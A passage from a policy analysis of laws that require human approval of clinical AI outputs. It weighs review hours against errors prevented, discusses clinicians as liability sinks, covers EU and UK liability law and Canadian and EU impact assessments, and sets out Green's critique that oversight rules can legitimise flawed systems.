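This would be little time to spend preventing a missed haemorrhage, but a lot to spend preventing an error that leads only to a second look. The estimate is also uncertain. The confidence interval calculated earlier for a test of 2,000 readings runs from 3 to 19 errors prevented per 1,000 cases, so preventing one error could take from under 2 hours to 11 hours.

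If the detection rate falls to 30% while the other rates stay the same, review adds 4 errors per 1,000 cases, so patients receive 400 more wrong results a year than they would without it. Radiologists still spend 3,333 hours a year on review, so a legislature that counted only hours and signatures would not detect the change.

Review time and the detection rate also depend on each other. The head CT test allowed five minutes per scan. An assessor who used the detection rate from that test but assumed two minutes per scan would underestimate the review time or overestimate the number of errors prevented. At five minutes per scan, review takes 8,333 hours a year, or about seven and a half hours per error prevented.

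The table compares the four options, assuming a detection rate of 60%, a false override rate of 2%, and no review of outputs unless the rule requires it. For the graded option, it also assumes that the law requires approval only for the riskiest fifth of scans, and that this fifth contains 60% of the software's errors. Under the last option, the software may act alone once its error rate is 3% or lower.

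| Rule | Hours of review per year | Wrong results if software errs in 5% of cases | Wrong results if software errs in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special requirement | 0 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Approval of every output | 3,333 | 3,900 | 2,760 |
| Approval for the riskiest fifth | 667 | 3,540 | 1,656 |
| Autonomy after evidence | 3,333 until the software qualifies, then audits only | 3,900 | 2,000 |

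Reviewing a fifth of the scans leaves fewer wrong results than reviewing all of them. The less accurate software makes only 2,000 errors in the other 80,000 scans. Radiologists would catch 1,200 of these but would wrongly change 1,560 correct results, so patients are better off if radiologists don't review those scans.

The advantage depends on knowing which scans are risky. If the law's criteria picked out errors no better than chance, reviewing a fifth of the scans would leave 4,780 wrong results, and requiring approval of every output would be safer. A law could also grade scans by how serious an error would be instead of how likely it is, for example by requiring approval for suspected strokes. The table counts every error equally, so it would not show the benefit of such a rule.

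A fixed law that requires human approval of every output can become harmful as products improve, because this approval makes results worse with better software. Allowing software to act autonomously once evidence supports it avoids this problem, but requires a body that can judge the evidence and withdraw permission when the software gets worse.

The table leaves out delay. A two-minute approval may come hours after the scan if no radiologist is free. In the example, review prevents errors for 1.1% of patients. If waiting harmed more than 1.1% of patients, and the harm was as serious as that of an average error, review would do more harm than good. A delay of a few hours rarely matters for a routine scan but can matter for a stroke.

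Lost access is harder to estimate. Clinicians could use 3,333 hours for 10,000 appointments of 20 minutes each, although a radiologist's time cannot simply replace a general practitioner's. Long waits may also lead patients to use software that no clinician supervises. In the King's College London survey, 25% of people who had used chatbots for health advice gave long NHS waits as one of their main reasons. About a fifth had decided against seeking professional care because of a chatbot's response. The survey does not show that review requirements cause these waits, but a rule that lengthened them could increase unsupervised use.

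A human-control rule can also create false reassurance. A physician who receives a scan report signed by a radiologist may assume that the radiologist examined the scan closely, even if the radiologist spent only five seconds on it before signing. The physician may then rely on the report more than on an unsigned one and order fewer further tests. An assessor could measure this effect by giving physicians the same report with and without a signature and recording what they do next.

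### Who answers for the errors

A rule that requires approval makes a named clinician responsible for approving every result. Critics argue that this makes clinicians a "liability sink", meaning that they take the blame for errors that others are better able to prevent. At a discussion hosted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, participants from 18 organisations said that liability often falls on clinicians who have little influence over a product's design or deployment. According to the UK government report, they thought clinicians, and by extension the NHS, might bear most of the financial risk. Contracts and the label "decision support" can add to the liability that clinicians bear.

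Crootof and colleagues describe the same problem using terms from earlier research. A human in the loop can be a "liability sponge", who takes the legal and moral blame, or a "moral crumple zone", who takes it in a way that protects the technology and the people behind it. They report that American judges regularly hold the human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots, rather than the more distant people who designed or bought the robots. Public opinion may add to the pressure on clinicians. In the King's College London survey, if AI and a clinician missed a problem on a scan, 34% of people would hold the clinician most responsible, 24% the hospital and 6% the developer.

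The usual reply is that someone must answer to the patient. Verdicchio and Perin argue that software cannot do this because it is not aware of its decisions as its own. Blaming it would have no meaning for society, and treating it as responsible could relieve the people who built or used it of responsibility. A patient whose cancer was missed needs someone who can explain what happened and put it right, and the treating physician is often the obvious person.

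This reply justifies a named person but does not settle who should pay. Representatives of health professions in the UK commission's research expected professional accountability to stay with clinicians, but distinguished it from legal liability for harm. A legislature could make the same distinction. The physician would explain the error to the patient, while the manufacturer would pay for software defects and the hospital for a workload that made proper review impossible. The physician or the physician's insurer would pay only for carelessness under conditions that allowed proper review.

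Current law only partly supports this division. EU states must implement a new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. The directive covers software, and Bauer notes that it includes duties to disclose evidence, as well as presumptions that can help an injured person prove a defect and its effects. A manufacturer's liability to the patient does not shrink because someone else, such as a radiologist who should have caught the error, also contributed to the harm. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025. National negligence law still governs most claims against clinicians and hospitals.

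Liability is less certain in the United Kingdom. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that in every group that answered the commission's call for evidence, at least 77% thought the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. NHS Resolution, which handles compensation claims against the NHS in England, has published guidance on how its schemes apply to AI. The commission's final report recognised the danger of a liability sink. However, Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors, regretted that the commission made no specific proposals to update product liability law, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. Medical Protection has a financial interest in that change, but it is right that there is a gap.

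American developers can limit their liability through contracts. The law review article *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. This would suit autonomy after evidence particularly well, since a legislature could let software act alone only if its manufacturer accepted liability for its errors. A rule that requires a clinician to approve every output may protect developers better than patients unless lawmakers state what happens when the clinician approves an error that no reasonable reviewer would have noticed.

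### How existing impact assessments treat human control

Before proposing the AI Act, the European Commission estimated what compliance would cost. Its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* put the cost at €6,000 to €7,000 once per application, plus €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The explanatory text published with the proposal describes the annual sum as the cost of the time users spend on human oversight.

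At €60 an hour, that sum buys only 83 to 133 hours of individual review, enough to approve 2,500 to 4,000 scans at two minutes each. Approving 100,000 scans would cost about €200,000. The estimate may be reasonable for a person who monitors a system and steps in occasionally, which Article 14 often permits, but it would be badly misleading for a law requiring approval of every output.

Such estimates are also easy to misapply. The study behind them put total annual compliance costs for an average AI product at about €30,000, or roughly 17% of the investment, according to DataGuidance's summary. Critics of the Act applied the 17% to all AI spending and estimated a cost of more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), the think tank that worked on the study, objected that the main costs apply only to high-risk systems. The critics had also used an upper estimate that included what companies would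 have spent anyway.

Canada uses an impact assessment to decide when a human is necessary. Federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire, before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions about people or businesses. It produces a score and an impact level from I to IV, which reflects how severe and how reversible the effects could be. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

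Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a working example of graded requirements, and it links the human's role to the consequences of a mistake. A department that reports enough safeguards can reduce its score by 15%, which may lower the impact level and remove the need for a human decision. Some medical risk scores have the same weakness. The department answers the questions itself, and the requirement for a human does not depend on evidence that human decisions are better. The assessment also has little direct effect on clinical AI, because the provinces run most Canadian health care and device regulation is separate.

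Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, how they will implement human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong. The duty covers public bodies and private providers of public services, but only for systems listed in Annex III, with some exceptions. It also covers certain credit and insurance uses.

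Article 27 covers AI medical devices only if Annex III also lists their use. A public hospital would therefore have to assess software for emergency triage but not software that looks for haemorrhages on head CTs, although a wrong result from either could be fatal. In that assessment, the hospital only has to describe its oversight measures, not estimate how many errors they prevent or compare them with another arrangement.

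### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Green argues that they rely on people to judge an algorithm's outputs, which research shows people often cannot do reliably. The policies therefore offer weak protection, but they make it easier for an agency to adopt a system it would otherwise struggle to defend. In a passage quoted by Crootof and colleagues, Green says that oversight rules often legitimise "faulty and controversial algorithms" without addressing their underlying problems. When a system fails, the blame can fall on the employee who approved its output instead of on the officials who chose the system.

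Michigan used a program called MIDAS to detect fraud in unemployment benefits, accuse people of it, and begin seizing their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations to be wrong, compared with 44% in cases a human had reviewed. After a lawsuit, the state committed to involving a human in every fraud decision.

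The human reviewers appear to have helped, although the cases they saw may have differed from the others. But a process that wrongly accuses people in 44% of cases is indefensible, and it would satisfy a rule that requires only that a human take part. A hospital could similarly defend a poor sepsis model by pointing out that a physician considers every alert.

One reply to Green is that medicine has safeguards that Michigan's benefits office lacked. Regulators examine many devices before sale, and clinicians can often check an output against the patient or the scan. This reply works well for products like the Swedish mammography software, whose workflow researchers tested in a randomised trial. It is much weaker for decision support that is exempt from FDA review, where the physician's expected review replaces the regulator's, which is close to what Green fears.

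Defenders of oversight rules can also argue that repealing them would not remove flawed systems. Hospitals might use the same software with nobody checking it, and even mediocre review can prevent serious harm. This is a good argument against simply deleting a requirement, but it gives little reason to prefer approval of every output to stricter testing, because a legislature can require both, or replace review with testing.

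Crootof and colleagues share much of Green's concern but draw a less sweeping conclusion. They argue that a human who corrects few errors may still be valuable for explaining decisions or hearing objections. They want lawmakers to name these purposes and regulate the whole system, including its design and the organisation that uses it.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before the agency could use it. The public would have a say in whether it went ahead. In medicine, these requirements could delay useful products, and small hospitals could not afford to run their own studies. A regulator could reduce the burden by accepting a manufacturer's study for hospitals with similar staff and workloads. The test of head CT software described earlier would take about 330 hours of radiologists' time, including the scans they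 read without the software. That is a tenth of the time that a rule requiring approval of 100,000 scans would take in its first year.
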